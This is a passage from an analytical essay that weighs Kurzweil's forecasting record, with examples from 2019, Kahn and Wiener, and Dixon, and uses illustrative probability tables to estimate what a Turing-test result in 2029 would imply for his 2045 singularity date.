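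Older forecasts show a similar pattern. In Muehlhauser's account of Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list, the four forecasts that the panel rated highest were about cheap worldwide communication, computers in business, satellite broadcasting and uses for lasers. Of the four rated lowest, two were about human hibernation and one was about using nuclear explosives for mining and power. Kahn and Wiener were not applying Kurzweil's law, so the difference probably has more to do with the fields than with Kurzweil.

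One commenter under Armstrong's post, who had looked at the lists for both 2009 and 2019, thought Kurzweil generally did much better on software than on hardware and biology. Several software forecasts for 2019, such as live captions in glasses and translation apps for ordinary conversation, had come true only in the last few years. The commenter doubted that anyone could have predicted them in 1999 by extrapolating from how well language software worked then.

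Kurzweil's forecasts about virtual reality were among his worst, even though the technology depends heavily on computing. Armstrong's volunteers agreed unanimously, apart from those who gave no verdict, that five forecasts for 2019 were false, and all five were about virtual presence or touch. Kurzweil had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room. He had also expected many people to prefer virtual contact even when their partner was nearby. Cheaper computing can improve the images, but it can't produce a sense of touch by itself or make people want to wear the equipment.

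A correct price curve can still lead to a wrong forecast about behaviour. In Luu's review, Dixon correctly expected phone lines to get much cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them, but people bought mobile phones instead.

The table below sets out how far a pass in the bet's Turing test in 2029 should raise trust in Kurzweil's other dates.

| Domain | What has to happen besides cheaper computing | Effect on trust |
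|---|---|---|
| AI on work that a computer can check | Better training methods and large budgets | Considerable |
| AI on judgment and learning on the job | New methods that work outside tests | Moderate |
| Brain implants | Durable electrodes, safe surgery and long trials | Slight |
| Medicine and ageing | Treatments that work, and years of trials | Slight |
| Nanotechnology | A practical way to build and power the machines | Very slight |
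| Social acceptance | People want the product and regulators allow it | Almost none |

Kurzweil could reasonably object that these domains will not stay separate. If AI becomes good enough at research, the obstacles in the second column may fall much faster than they have so far. That may well happen, but the argument depends on what AI could do and not on his graphs. It is a reason to think some of his forecasts are more likely to come true, but not a reason to put more trust in the method he used to date them.

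### What this means for 2045

The chance that the singularity will arrive in 2045 depends only partly on how far the method can be trusted. To calculate it, suppose that the 2045 forecast has a 60% chance of coming true if the method is reliable and a 5% chance if it isn't. These numbers are again only illustrations, and 60% is generous for a forecast so far ahead.

| What happens by the end of 2029 | Trust in the method | Chance for 2045 |
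|---|---|---|
| AI succeeds, and nobody counts the rest | 43% | 29% |
| AI succeeds; implants and nanotechnology miss | 25% | 19% |
| The same, but using only trust in implants and nanotechnology | 10% | About 10% |
| AI fails as well | 5% | 8% |

The third row seems the most relevant to the singularity as Kurzweil describes it, because people's merger with AI cannot be more likely than the brain link it depends on. If only the AI forecasts came true, they would establish only the part of the singularity forecast that doesn't require that link.

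Human-level AI in 2029 would still make Kurzweil's 2045 forecast more likely, because AI would have 16 years to work on the remaining problems. How much more likely depends on the speed of research, surgery and regulation, and his record is little help in estimating that. Someone could therefore think his method poor and still give the 2045 forecast a fair chance.

Vinge's older definition does not require a merger, so under it an AI success might even suggest that 2045 is too late. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030* reports that by July 2026 Sam Altman was saying "We are, like, in the singularity now." If that is an acceptable use of the word, the forecast has come true 19 years early, although no brain has been connected to the cloud.

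Kurzweil's descriptions of the singularity leave room for this kind of drift. In its March 2026 article, RIA Novosti quotes him describing it as a profound transformation of human abilities, a millionfold expansion of intelligence, and the moment when people can no longer control AI. These could happen decades apart, or one could happen without the others. A second bet, with rules as detailed as those for the Turing test, would make 2045 a much better test of his method. The bet could be, for example, on whether at least a million healthy people have a working high-bandwidth link between their brains and outside computers by the end of that year.
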